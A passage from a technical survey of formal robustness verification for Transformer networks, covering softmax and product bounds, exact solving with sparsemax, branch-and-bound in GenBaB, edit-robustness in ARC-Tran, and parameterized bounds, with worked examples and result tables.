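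The gains were much smaller on SST-2, the version of the film-review data with only positive and negative labels. At a perturbation of 0.02 in every embedding coordinate, all four methods certified 68.8 per cent of instances. Log-sum-exp raised the share from 45.0 to 47.2 per cent at 0.1, and from 26.4 to 28.2 per cent at 0.16.

These networks are also an easy test of softmax bounds because their attention layers work on few positions. The SST-2 network condenses a 50-word sentence into 16 numbers before attention and has two positions, while the MNIST networks have two or four. *STR-Cert* (2024) later adopted the log-sum-exp bounds and their tangent planes for Vision Transformers, which split an image into patches and treat them like words.

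### GaLileo's planes

Zhang and colleagues presented GaLileo at the AI conference AAAI in 2024. It bounds the softmax directly with planes, without an intermediate curved bound. Over a box of scores, an attention weight reaches its minimum and maximum at two opposite corners. GaLileo's lower plane passes through the minimum, and its upper plane passes through the maximum.

GaLileo then chooses the slope for each score separately, holding the other scores at the corner. It takes the smaller of the slope at the corner and the average slope along the edge leading away from it. This avoids extending older methods for functions of one variable, which distinguish three cases depending on whether the function is convex, concave or a mix of the two on the given range. Covering every combination of $n$ scores that way would give up to $3^n$ cases, about 1.9 quadrillion for 32 words.

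In the two-key example this gives

$$0.119+0.105\,(z+2)\;\le\;w\;\le\;0.881-0.105\,(2-z),$$

or [0.329, 0.671] when the scores are equal. This is nearly the same as log-sum-exp, but the planes differ towards the ends of the range. At $z=-2$, GaLileo's lower plane gives the exact weight of 0.119, while the log-sum-exp tangent gives 0. At $z=2$, GaLileo's lower plane gives only 0.539 and the tangent gives 0.648.

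However, the formula as printed is not always sound. Suppose $t_1$ is in [0, 1] and $t_2$ is in [−1, 0]. The weight is lowest, at 0.5, when both scores are 0. The average slope along each edge from that corner is 0.231, and the slope at the corner is 0.25, so the formula uses 0.231 for both scores. At $t_1=1$ and $t_2=-1$, the lower plane reaches $0.5+0.231+0.231=0.962$, but the true weight is 0.881, because the formula does not account for the weight rising more slowly once both scores have moved.

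The paper's general theorem, which covers any function that is monotonic in each variable, has the same flaw. For $x+y-xy$ on the unit square, it gives the lower plane $x+y$, which equals 2 at (1, 1), where the function equals 1. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report that GaLileo's code is not public, so others cannot check whether the experiments used the printed formula. If the experiments did use it, some of the published radii may be too large, and part of the improvement over CROWN-BaF may be due to this error.

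### GaLileo's radii and running times

Zhang and colleagues trained Transformers with three to twelve layers and widths of 128 to 512 numbers per word. They compared GaLileo with CROWN-BaF on ten sentences per network. Each range below covers four widths and the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms.

| Data and depth | GaLileo's radius relative to CROWN-BaF's | Seconds per word, CROWN-BaF | Seconds per word, GaLileo |
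|---|---|---|---|
| SST, 3 layers | 1.00 to 1.09 | 5.5 to 6.5 | 5.6 to 6.5 |
| SST, 6 layers | 1.16 to 1.38 | 15.4 to 20.0 | 15.7 to 19.6 |
| SST, 12 layers | 1.16 to 1.31 | 52.2 to 74.1 | 51.8 to 72.3 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 1.13 to 1.33 | 5.4 to 7.5 | 5.4 to 6.7 |
| Yelp, 6 layers | 1.45 to 2.91 | 21.7 to 33.0 | 20.4 to 31.1 |

The paper claims radii up to 3.24 times as large as CROWN-BaF's, but the largest ratio in its results is 2.91, and most are below 1.5. The two methods' running times are nearly the same.

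Depth affects the radius much more than the choice of softmax bound does. For the narrowest SST networks, GaLileo raises the twelve-layer radius in the Euclidean norm from 0.0037 to 0.0047. With three layers, its radius is 0.337, about 70 times as large.

GaLileo still certifies smaller radii than DeepT, which uses zonotopes. On the six-layer Yelp network with 128 numbers per word, GaLileo's Euclidean radius is 0.0081, less than a tenth of DeepT's. With three layers the radii are close, at 0.181 for GaLileo and 0.194 for DeepT.

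Zhang and colleagues also put their softmax bounds into a zonotope verifier, which took roughly half as long as DeepT. Its radii were about 10 per cent larger than DeepT's at three layers and 2.3 to 3.1 times as large at twelve. At six layers, they were 11 per cent smaller in the Euclidean norm and 18 per cent smaller in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. Zonotopes require GaLileo's planes to be parallel, which can cancel the planes' advantage.

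The team then perturbed several words at once, and they describe this as the first certification of Transformers against $\ell_p$ perturbations of three or more words. DeepT had already handled changes to many words at once, but those changes were synonym substitutions. The team chose the words with the smallest individual radii, to imitate an attacker who picks the weakest points. The table gives average Euclidean radii for three-layer networks with 128 numbers per word.

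| Perturbed words | SST | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.149 | 0.070 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.022 |

Going from two words to five cuts the radius by more than two thirds but increases the time per search only from about 6 seconds to 7. The experiment shows that certifying five words is feasible, but it doesn't show that the new softmax bounds are responsible, because it includes no other verifier for comparison.

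### The tightest bound that score intervals allow

How much further could softmax bounds improve? Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi answered this in May 2026 for a verifier that has only an interval for each score and a fixed value for each word. The output is the average of the values $c_j$, weighted by the exponentials $y_j=e^{t_j}$:

$$R=\frac{\sum_j c_j\,y_j}{\sum_j y_j} .$$

If only one score $y_i$ varies, $R$ has the form $(c_iy_i+A)/(y_i+D)$ with $A$ and $D$ fixed. Its derivative has the sign of $c_iD-A$, which doesn't depend on $y_i$, so $R$ is monotonic in $y_i$. Each score in turn can therefore be moved to one of its endpoints without reducing $R$, so the maximum lies at a corner of the box. This is a classical result about ratios of linear functions, but a box for $n$ scores has $2^n$ corners.

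When the values are fixed, sorting them reduces the number of corners to check. Raising a word's score pulls the average towards that word's value, so it increases the average only if the value is above it. At the maximum, words with values above the average therefore have their highest scores and the rest their lowest. A sorted list of $n$ values can be divided at $n+1$ points, so 32 words give 33 candidates instead of about 4.3 billion.

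Take three words with values 0, 9 and 10 and scores in [−1, 1]. If the word with value 10 has score 1 and the others have score −1, the output is 8.83. Raising the score of the word with value 9 to 1 increases the output to 8.90. This is the maximum, since the two remaining candidates give all three words the same score and an output of 6.33. The minimum is found in the same way, starting with the word with the lowest value.

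No sound method that uses only the score intervals and the values can give a tighter bound, because every corner is a possible input given only that information. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compared this optimum with the log-sum-exp bounds and their own reimplementation of GaLileo on 600 randomly generated problems for each number of keys. The figures are average distances between the certified lower bound on the margin and the lowest margin that an attack found.

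| Keys | Log-sum-exp | GaLileo reimplementation | Exact optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.471 | 0.456 |
| 8 | 0.589 | 0.523 | 0.497 |
| 16 | 0.632 | 0.553 | 0.521 |

The reimplementation achieves 70 to 80 per cent of the possible improvement over log-sum-exp. Even the exact optimum leaves 82 to 87 per cent of the distance in the log-sum-exp column. Some of the remaining distance may be due to attacks that missed the worst input, but none of it can come from the softmax bound.

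To use the optimum in a verifier, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi work backward from the margin to the attention layer, where the margin is a sum of attention weights times input-dependent coefficients. The verifier replaces each coefficient with its lower bound, which is sound because attention weights are never negative, and computes the exact minimum. Back-substitution stops there because the result is a number, so for networks with further nonlinear layers after attention, they also run ordinary CROWN and keep the better result.

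On a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, with each image cut into 16 patches, the share of correctly classified images that were certified at $\epsilon=0.03$ rose from 20.3 to 77.8 per cent. On a complete one-layer block for Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the combined method raised the share of all test images certified at $\epsilon=0.02$ from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent. It improved the bound for 99.7 per cent of the correctly classified images at that radius, but for only 31 per cent at $\epsilon=0.01$. At the smaller radius the scores vary less and the planes already fit well, so an exact number improves the bound less.

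### Score intervals from loose products

Separate intervals for each score don't capture how the scores depend on each other. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) therefore tracks the differences between scores directly, much as DeepT does, and gets tighter softmax bounds. Several of Wei and colleagues' formulas can use some of this information because they accept separately computed ranges for the differences.

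The score intervals may also be too wide to begin with, because each score is a sum of query-key products. In the running example, $q=1+d$ and $k=1-d$, with $d$ between −0.5 and 0.5. Here, their product is one word's score, and the other word's score is fixed at 1. The table gives the exact range of the first word's attention weight for each method's score interval.

| Source of the score interval | Score | Attention weight |
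|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [0.25, 2.25] | [0.32, 0.78] |
| CROWN-BaF | [0.75, 1.75] | [0.44, 0.68] |
| DeepT-Fast | [0.75, 1.25] | [0.44, 0.56] |
| True range | [0.75, 1] | [0.44, 0.50] |

CROWN-BaF's score interval makes the range of the attention weight almost four times too wide, even though the softmax step is exact. Wei and colleagues left tight convex bounds for the products in attention to future work, and Zhang and colleagues proposed no new ones either. Ataei later argued that attention is hard to certify because of these products, not the softmax.

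## Exact solving, branch-and-bound and new architectures (2022 to 2025)

The verifiers described so far make a single pass through the network, so extra computing time doesn't help if the result is inconclusive. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers used extra time to run exact solvers on small Transformers, adjust the bounds with an optimiser, and split hard problems into easier cases. Others extended single-pass methods to decoder-only Transformers and text recognition.

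### An exact solver for sparsemax attention

Liao and colleagues replaced the softmax with sparsemax, whose linear pieces a mixed-integer solver can represent exactly. Sparsemax subtracts a common threshold from all the scores and replaces negative results by zero:

$$w_i=\max(0,\;t_i-\tau),\qquad\text{with }\tau\text{ chosen so that }\sum_i w_i=1 .$$

For the scores 1, 0.8 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. For a fixed set of $s$ words with positive weight, the threshold is the sum of their scores minus 1, all divided by $s$, so every weight is a linear function of the scores. Each possible set gives one linear piece, and $n$ words have $2^n-1$ possible sets.

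The encoding avoids listing all the sets by sorting the scores. It multiplies them by a permutation matrix whose entries are binary variables. Another binary variable for each place in the sorted list indicates whether the word there has a positive weight. The word in place $k$ has a positive weight if 1 plus $k$ times its score exceeds the sum of the $k$ highest scores.

The query-key products, the weighted sum of the values and the division by $s$ all become quadratic constraints. Solvers typically bound each product above and below with planes, then split the ranges of its factors until the remaining gap is negligible. The result is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example.

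The test application was a lane departure warning, which predicts from one second of driving data whether a car is about to leave its lane. The input had ten time steps with 14 features each, and only the last time step could change. The Transformer had one layer with two attention heads. The resulting problem had about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables. Most of these variables are for sorting, since each head needs a 10 × 10 matrix for each of the ten positions, which makes 2,000 entries across both heads. With 32 words and four heads, sorting alone would take about 131,000 variables per layer.

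On five test inputs, the solver needed 39 minutes on average, and some runs reached the one-hour time limit. Two shortcuts reduced the average to under four minutes. One computes the exact range of each sparsemax weight from the ranges of the scores, which rules out many cases in advance. The other searches the ball in stages, starting with the inputs closest to the original, because adversarial examples usually lie nearby. If time runs out, the stages already searched still give a certified radius.

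Switching to sparsemax did not reduce accuracy on this task. The one-layer network classified 98.3 per cent of the cases correctly with sparsemax and 98.0 per cent with softmax. However, the proof does not apply to existing softmax Transformers, whose owners would have to retrain them with sparsemax first.

Exact distances allow fair comparisons between architectures, whereas a difference in lower bounds might only reflect how loose the verifier is on each network. Liao and colleagues trained five Transformers and five ordinary feed-forward networks of similar size and tested each on 20 inputs. The feed-forward networks were robust at a radius of 0.01 in the $\ell_1$ norm in all 100 tests, but the Transformers were robust in only 69 of 100, despite being slightly more accurate on this task.

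### Letting an optimiser choose the bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN-BaF set their bounding lines and planes by fixed rules, one operation at a time, without using the property to be proved.

In 2021 Xu and colleagues introduced a method for ReLU networks, now called α-CROWN, that treats the slope $\lambda$ of each uncertain ReLU's lower line as adjustable between 0 and 1. A gradient method can adjust all the slopes in the network together to raise the lower bound on the margin. Every combination of slopes gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time.

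Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, did the same for products. Three members of the group had also worked on CROWN-BaF, whose paper gives two lower planes and two upper planes with equal mean gaps but uses only one of each. The new method takes a weighted average of each pair:

$$xy\;\ge\;\alpha\,(l_yx+l_xy-l_xl_y)+(1-\alpha)(u_yx+u_xy-u_xu_y),$$

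$$xy\;\le\;\beta'(u_yx+l_xy-l_xu_y)+(1-\beta')(l_yx+u_xy-u_xl_y).$$

The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ can take any value between 0 and 1, because a weighted average of two sound upper planes is also a sound upper plane, and the same holds for lower planes.

In the running example, $q=1+d$ and $k=1-d$, with $d$ between −0.5 and 0.5. The two upper planes are $1.25+d$ and $1.25-d$, so their weighted average is $1.25+(2\beta'-1)d$, which has a maximum of $1.25+|\beta'-0.5|$. CROWN-BaF's choice corresponds to $\beta'=1$ and gives an upper bound of 1.75. Reducing $\beta'$ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the bound linearly to 1.25. All these planes have the same mean gap, so they can be ranked only by their effect on the final bound.

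Huang and colleagues' bounds of 2026 also start from weighted averages of these planes, but interpolating between the planes and optimising the weights predates their work. The same formulas appear in an earlier draft, *Formal Verification for Neural Networks with General Nonlinearities via Branch-and-Bound*. The draft is undated, but it builds on the March 2023 release of the verifier α,β-CROWN, and Shi, Jin and colleagues (2023) presented a workshop poster with the same title.

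The draft's software extends α,β-CROWN and auto_LiRPA, the library that computes its affine bounds. Both the draft and the 2024 paper list multiplication among the operations for which α,β-CROWN previously had no optimisable bounds. Both give the product formulas in an appendix, as preparation for branch-and-bound, their main subject.

### Splitting a problem into cases

Branch-and-bound starts when the optimised bounds fail to prove the property. The verifier picks one neuron, splits its range into two cases, and computes new bounds for each. It splits any case it cannot prove again. If it proves every case, the property holds on the whole perturbation set, because the cases cover it.

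GenBaB, by Shi, Jin and colleagues, extends branch-and-bound from ReLUs to products, quotients, exponentials and other operations. Splitting a ReLU at 0 makes it linear on each side, so one split removes its approximation error. A product stays nonlinear after any number of splits, but narrower ranges bring the bounding planes closer to it.

In the running example, the verifier can split the range of $q$ at 1. In the case $q\le1$, CROWN-BaF's upper plane is still $1.25+d$, so if the verifier lets $d$ range over its full interval, the bound is 1.75, as before the split. To use the split, the verifier adds a nonnegative multiple of $1-q$ to the upper bound, which is sound because $1-q$ is never negative in this case. Since $1-q=-d$, adding it once cancels the $d$ and lowers the bound to 1.25. Such a multiplier is the β in the name α,β-CROWN, and the verifier optimises it by gradient along with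 the other parameters.

Adjusting the planes as well tightens the bound further. With the narrower range of $q$, the second upper plane becomes $1-0.5d$. Weighting it by two thirds and the first plane by one third cancels $d$ and leaves a bound of 1.083. The case $q\ge1$ gives the same bound by symmetry.

| Method | Bound on $qk$ at $r=0.5$ | Largest $r$ at which it proves $qk<1.5$ |
|---|---|---|
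| CROWN-BaF | [0.75, 1.75] | 0.41 |
| Optimised planes | [0.75, 1.25] | 0.71 |
| Optimised planes and one split | [0.75, 1.08] | 1.22 |
| True range | [0.75, 1] | no limit |

One split reduces the excess of the upper bound from 0.25 to 0.083, but only for a single product, and an attention layer can contain half a million products. Twenty successive splits, each applied to every existing case, would create about a million cases, so the verifier has to choose its splits carefully.

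### Where to split, and which neuron

For each type of operation, Shi and colleagues choose the split point that minimises the total gap between the upper and lower bounds over the two parts. They compute the best points for many ranges in advance, which takes about 12 minutes for a vision Transformer, and store them in a table. The verifier then looks up the nearest entry.

For a product by itself, the best split point by this measure is always the middle. If the ranges of the two factors have widths $a$ and $b$, the total gap is $a^2b^2/2$. Splitting the first range into parts of widths $a_1$ and $a_2$ makes it $(a_1^2+a_2^2)\,b^2/2$, which is smallest when the parts are equal. The table matters more for functions that bend unevenly. For the exponential on [−2, 2], bounded by chords and tangents, the best split is near 0.6 because the curve is steeper on the right. This split leaves about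 a quarter less total gap than a split at 0.

Choosing the neuron to split is harder, because computing the real bounds for every candidate would take too long, so GenBaB estimates them. During the first pass, the verifier saves affine bounds on each candidate neuron in terms of the network's input. To assess a split, it recalculates the bounds of the operations the neuron feeds into, then substitutes the saved bounds instead of working back through the earlier layers. CROWN-BaF used saved bounds in a similar way to speed up its bound computation.

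An older rule for ReLU networks stops at the neuron and drops the remaining linear terms. On a four-layer network with sine activations, optimised bounds alone proved 4 of 100 hard cases, and branch-and-bound with a generalised version of that rule proved 9. The shortcut raised the number to 56, and the table of split points raised it to 60.

### Results on vision Transformers

Shi, Jin and colleagues tested GenBaB on four vision Transformers that they had trained to resist attacks. The networks classify CIFAR-10 images, small colour photographs in ten categories. In the tests, each pixel value could change by up to 1/255. They removed images that plain CROWN could already certify or on which an attack succeeded, then kept at most 100 per network. GenBaB had five minutes for branch-and-bound on each image.

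| Network | DeepT | Optimised bounds, no splitting | Splitting ReLUs only | GenBaB | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 | 67 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 | 92 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 | 69 |

GenBaB certifies 242 of the 300 images, while optimised bounds without splitting certify 22. Splitting only the ReLUs in the feed-forward parts already certifies 235, so it accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Also splitting products, exponentials and the other operations adds seven images. The experiment therefore strongly supports branch-and-bound on shallow Transformers but gives only weak evidence for splitting inside attention. With such a small perturbation, the attention scores may vary so little that the bounding planes already fit well.

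Results on LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, are similar. Like Transformers, LSTMs multiply pairs of perturbed values, but the tested ones contained no ReLUs. Across three networks, GenBaB raised the number of certified images from 107 to 118, out of the 298 on which attacks had failed.

The figures also don't isolate the effect of optimising the product planes, because the 22 images certified without splitting reflect all the adjustable bounds together, including the lower lines of the ReLUs. The details of the branching matter a great deal. The earlier draft, which mostly split ranges into three equal parts, reports only 101 certified images, although the network descriptions, number of test images and results without splitting are the same.

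DeepT certifies only two of the 300 test images, all of which CROWN's back-substitution fails to certify. This supports Huang and colleagues' view that zonotopes are no more precise than back-substitution, at least for one or two layers and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations. It doesn't settle the question for six layers, where DeepT had a large advantage over CROWN-BaF.

The group also ran GenBaB on the digit classifiers of Wei and colleagues, who had introduced the log-sum-exp bounds on the softmax. The table shows how many of 500 images each method certified when pixels could change by 0.02.

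| Network | Wei and colleagues | Optimised bounds, no splitting | GenBaB | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 406 | 444 | 450 | 463 |
| Medium | 358 | 388 | 455 | 479 |
| Large | 206 | 176 | 232 | 482 |

On the large network, the optimised bounds without splitting do worse than Wei and colleagues' fixed bounds, so optimisation does not always make up for a looser treatment of the softmax. GenBaB does better than both but leaves 250 images undecided. Since GenBaB's branching doesn't depend on the underlying bounds, a verifier could combine it with the log-sum-exp planes.

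GenBaB became part of α,β-CROWN, which won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition in 2023 and 2024. One benchmark from the 2023 competition checks whether a neural network's operating plan for an electric grid satisfies physical constraints. Its computations include products and sines but no attention. An attack found a violation in one of the 23 cases, and GenBaB proved the other 22. The verifier proved 16 without splitting, and 18 or 21 when it split only ReLUs, depending on how it chose which ones to split.

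### Edits that change the length of a sentence

A ball around each embedding can't represent an inserted or deleted word. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni, 2024) addresses this with ARC-Tran, a system that verifies classifiers built on decoder-only Transformers. In these networks, which underlie most large language models, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions.

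The user defines the perturbation set as a short list of editing rules. Each rule specifies which words it matches, what may replace them, and how often it may apply. For example, one rule may delete "to" or "the" once, and another may change "movie" to "film" or "movies" once. These rules turn "to the movie" into nine strings, including the original. The classifier is robust if it gives all nine the same label.

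The number of edited strings grows quickly with the number of edits, so ARC, an earlier system for recurrent networks, avoids enumerating them. After each word, ARC groups the edited strings that have reached the same point with the same edits used, and encloses the network's possible states for each group in one shape. A 20-word sentence with up to three deletions can have 1,351 versions, but at most about 80 groups. The method works because a recurrent network's next state depends only on its current state and the next word.

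In a Transformer, the next state depends on all earlier words, so one shape per group is no longer enough. ARC-Tran solves this by computing attention as a running average. Let $t_i$ be the score of word $i$ for a given query, $v_i$ its value, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Starting with $g_1=t_1$ and $f_1=v_1$, each further word updates two quantities:

$$f_i=\sigma(t_i-g_{i-1})\,v_i+\sigma(g_{i-1}-t_i)\,f_{i-1},\qquad g_i=\log\bigl(e^{g_{i-1}}+e^{t_i}\bigr).$$

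Here $g_i$ is the logarithm of the softmax denominator so far, and $f_i$ is the attention output so far. For three words with values 0, 9 and 10 and equal scores, the average after two words is 4.5. The third word gets a weight of one third, so the new average is $10/3+4.5\times2/3\approx6.33$, the same result as ordinary attention. The two weights in each update add to 1, and the update needs only the previous $f$ and $g$, so ARC's grouping applies again.

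Deletions also shift the positions of later words. Transformers encode word order by adding a position vector to each word's embedding. If an edit deletes "to" from "to the", then "the" moves from the second position to the first and needs the first position vector. ARC-Tran therefore keeps word and position vectors separate until it has determined each word's position in the edited string.

Zhang and colleagues also use the verifier during training, to minimise the worst loss over the edited strings. They report that the resulting models are more robust to such edits than models trained with existing methods, and that ARC-Tran can certify a high proportion of their answers. The theorem covers only one layer, so it does not provide the same shortcut for deep language models.

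### Reading text in images

*STR-Cert* extends DeepPoly to scene text recognition, which reads text in photographs, such as the characters on a number plate. It aims to prove that the recognised text stays the same however each pixel varies within a small interval. The paper presents this as the first certification of text recognition models and of vision Transformers.

The vision Transformer in this system outputs one symbol for each position in the word, followed by an end marker. Changing any symbol before the end marker changes the text, so the verifier must prove a positive margin at every position. With 40 possible symbols, a five-letter word and its end marker require 6 × 39 = 234 margins, compared with one for a two-class sentiment classifier.

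Two parts that vision Transformers add to the text version cause no loss of precision, because both are affine operations, which DeepPoly already handles. One cuts an image into patches and multiplies each patch by fixed weights, which is equivalent to a convolution. The other adds a fixed position vector. For the softmax, STR-Cert refines existing bounds with the constraint that the weights sum to 1. For instance, if all but one of the weights add up to at least 0.4, the remaining one can't exceed 0.6.

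The method also covers two older designs that combine convolutional and recurrent networks. One assigns a symbol to each narrow slice of the image, then merges repeated symbols and removes blanks. Several sequences can therefore produce the same word, so STR-Cert determines which symbols are possible in each slice and checks that every combination produces the original word. Requiring every symbol to stay fixed would cause false alarms. The experiments cover all three designs on six datasets of text images, whereas most earlier verification work used simple benchmarks such as handwritten digits.

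## Bounds with adjustable parameters (January 2026)

The 2023 work on convex softmax bounds left the products in attention for later. Four of the researchers involved took them up in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, which Huang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026. The paper replaces CROWN-BaF's fixed planes with two families of planes whose slopes an optimiser can adjust for the property being proved. The rest of the verifier, including its bounds on exponentials and ReLUs, follows the 2020 design.

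### What a proof needs from a bound

CROWN-BaF's planes have the smallest possible mean gap, but Huang and colleagues argue that this is the wrong goal. The network is robust if the margin is positive at $X^*$, the input in the perturbation set where the margin is smallest, so the verifier's bound needs to be close to the true margin there. The mean gap gives equal weight to every combination of $x$ and $y$ in the box, including combinations that no input produces. It also measures the error of one operation relative to the layer just before it, whereas a proof depends on the bound after back-substitution to the input. Shi and colleagues had already made this last objection in their GenBaB paper.

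Nobody can design planes around $X^*$ in advance, because finding $X^*$ would amount to solving the verification problem. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the slopes as adjustable parameters and optimise them for each property and input.

The running example supports this conclusion, but it also shows that the argument about $X^*$ is incomplete. In the example, $q=1+d$ and $k=1-d$, with $d$ between −0.5 and 0.5, and the claim to prove is that $qk$ stays below 1.5. The product is largest at $d=0$, where it equals 1. At this worst input, CROWN-BaF's upper plane, $1.25+d$, is only 0.25 above the product and well below 1.5. The proof fails at $d=0.5$, where the plane reaches 1.75 although the product is only 0.75. The constant bound 1.25 has the same gap at the worst input and the same mean gap over the box, yet it proves the claim. A small gap at $X^*$ is therefore necessary but not sufficient.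 Whether the proof succeeds depends on the bound's own worst value over the perturbation set, which is the quantity that Huang and colleagues' optimiser works on.

### A quadratic bound and its tangent planes

The tangent family applies the idea behind the 2023 softmax bounds to products. It bounds $xy$ from below by a convex function and uses that function's tangent planes.

Let $m_x$ and $m_y$ be the midpoints of the ranges of $x$ and $y$, and let $r_x$ and $r_y$ be half their widths. Huang and colleagues prove that, among all convex quadratic functions that stay below $xy$ on the box, the following one has the smallest mean gap:

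$$L(x,y)=xy+\frac{r_y}{2r_x}(x-m_x)^2+\frac{r_x}{2r_y}(y-m_y)^2-r_xr_y .$$

Its mean gap is $\tfrac23 r_xr_y$, while the best plane has a mean gap of $r_xr_y$. The matching upper bound is concave and has the same mean gap:

$$U(x,y)=xy-\frac{r_y}{2r_x}(x-m_x)^2-\frac{r_x}{2r_y}(y-m_y)^2+r_xr_y .$$

The formulas become simpler in coordinates that rescale the box to a square. Set $s=(x-m_x)/r_x$ and $t=(y-m_y)/r_y$, so that both run from −1 to 1. The product then splits into an affine part and a remainder:

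$$xy=A+r_xr_y\,st,\qquad A=m_yx+m_xy-m_xm_y .$$

Affine bounds reproduce $A$ exactly, so only $st$ needs a bound. In these coordinates the two quadratic bounds are

$$\frac{(s+t)^2}{2}-1\;\le\;st\;\le\;1-\frac{(s-t)^2}{2}.$$

The lower bound is convex because it is a squared linear expression minus a constant. It lies below $st$ by $1-(s^2+t^2)/2$, which is zero at the four corners of the square and positive everywhere else on it. Since $s^2$ and $t^2$ each average one third over the square, the mean gap is two thirds.

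Huang and colleagues prove in an appendix that this is optimal, but there is also a short proof that uses only the corners. A convex quadratic lower bound has the form $\tfrac12(ps^2+2cst+gt^2)$ plus linear terms plus a constant $h$. Let $T=(p+g)/2$. Convexity requires $c\le T$, and the average height over the square is $T/3+h$. At the corners $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$ the product $st$ is −1, so averaging the bound over these two corners gives $T-c+h\le-1$. Similarly, the other two corners give $T+c+h\le1$. Adding five sixths of the first inequality to one sixth of the second gives $T-\tfrac23c+h\le-\tfrac23$. Because $c\le T$, the average height $T/3+h$ is also at most $-\tfrac23$. The average of $st$ is zero, so the mean gap of any convex quadratic lower bound is at least two thirds.

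The verifier cannot use the quadratic bounds directly, because back-substitution requires affine expressions. It picks a point $(x_0,y_0)$ in the box and uses the tangent plane there. The simplest choice is the midpoint, which gives

$$A-r_xr_y\;\le\;xy\;\le\;A+r_xr_y .$$

In the running example, both midpoints are 1 and both half-widths are 0.5, so these planes are $q+k-1.25$ and $q+k-0.75$. Because $q+k$ always equals 2, the product lies in [0.75, 1.25]. The midpoint planes give $q$ and $k$ equal coefficients, so $d$ cancels and the upper limit falls from CROWN-BaF's 1.75 to 1.25 before any optimisation.

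DeepT-Fast, the faster of the two 2021 zonotope variants, produced the same interval. For perturbations made of independent noise symbols, the midpoint planes express DeepT-Fast's multiplication rule in a form that back-substitution can use. Unlike a zonotope, the tangent family also allows non-parallel planes, because the lower and upper bounds can have different tangent points.

### Interpolating between the fixed planes

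Huang and colleagues' other family consists of the weighted averages of the two pairs of planes in the 2020 paper by Shi and colleagues, all of which share the same minimal mean gap. With a parameter $\alpha$ between −1 and 1, the lower planes are

$$xy\;\ge\;(m_y+\alpha r_y)\,x+(m_x+\alpha r_x)\,y-m_xm_y-r_xr_y-\alpha(m_xr_y+m_yr_x),$$

and the upper planes, with a separate parameter $\beta$ in the same range, are

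$$xy\;\le\;(m_y-\beta r_y)\,x+(m_x+\beta r_x)\,y-m_xm_y+r_xr_y+\beta(m_xr_y-m_yr_x).$$

Setting both parameters to −1 gives CROWN-BaF's planes, and setting them to 1 gives the alternative pair. Setting them to 0 gives the midpoint planes, so the two families overlap there. GenBaB optimises the same interpolated planes with a differently scaled weight, but Huang and colleagues don't cite it.

In the running example, the upper plane becomes $1.25-\beta d$. If the property concerns only $qk$, the best choice is $\beta=0$, but the product is usually part of a longer expression. A residual connection, for instance, adds the perturbed embedding back to the output of attention. The table gives the upper limits on $qk$, $qk+0.8d$ and $qk-0.8d$ for each choice of $\beta$.

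| Upper plane | $qk$ | $qk+0.8d$ | $qk-0.8d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-BaF ($\beta=-1$) | 1.75 | 2.15 | 1.35 |
| Midpoint ($\beta=0$) | 1.25 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| Alternative fixed plane ($\beta=1$) | 1.75 | 1.35 | 2.15 |
| Best interpolated plane | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Best tangent plane | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| True maximum | 1 | 1.16 | 1.16 |

No fixed plane does well in all three columns, although all three have the same mean gap. The best interpolated plane has $\beta=0$, $0.8$ and $-0.8$ for the three columns respectively, because these values make $d$ cancel from the whole expression. Adjustable parameters are useful in practice because the right slope for a product depends on what the network does with the product afterwards.

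Even with the best $\beta$, the limit for $qk$ alone is 0.25 above the true maximum. Ataei later analysed this kind of excess for methods that bound one operation at a time, whatever slopes they use.

### Why interpolation beats tangents

The paper compares the two families only by experiment, but the rescaled coordinates also allow an algebraic comparison. Let $w=s+t$, which runs from −2 to 2, and let $w_0$ be its value at the tangent point. Without the common affine part $A$ and the common factor $r_xr_y$, the lower bounds are as follows.

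| Lower bound on $st$ | Formula | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated plane | $\alpha w-1$ | 1 |
| Tangent plane | $w_0w-\tfrac12w_0^2-1$ | $1+\tfrac12w_0^2$ |
| Quadratic bound | $\tfrac12w^2-1$ | 2/3 |
| Both fixed planes together | $\lvert w\rvert-1$ | 1/3 |

The tangent plane depends on $x_0$ and $y_0$ only through $w_0$. The optimiser thus adjusts two numbers for each plane, but only their combination $w_0$ has any effect.

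For every tangent plane, some interpolated plane is at least as high everywhere on the box. If $w_0$ is between −1 and 1, choosing $\alpha=w_0$ gives an interpolated plane with the same slope that is higher by $w_0^2/2$. If $w_0$ is greater than 1, choosing $\alpha=1$ gives an interpolated plane that exceeds the tangent plane by $w(1-w_0)+w_0^2/2$. This gap is smallest at $w=2$, where it equals $(w_0-2)^2/2$, so it is never negative. The case of $w_0$ below −1 is symmetric. The midpoint plane, which belongs to both families, is the only tangent plane that no interpolated plane improves on. For upper bounds, the same argument applies with $s-t$ in place of $s+t$ and the signs reversed.

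The tangent family also leaves out the planes that CROWN-BaF uses, so it can do worse than the baseline. For $qk-d$ in the running example, CROWN-BaF's upper plane gives a limit of 1.25, which is the true maximum, while the best tangent plane gives 1.375.

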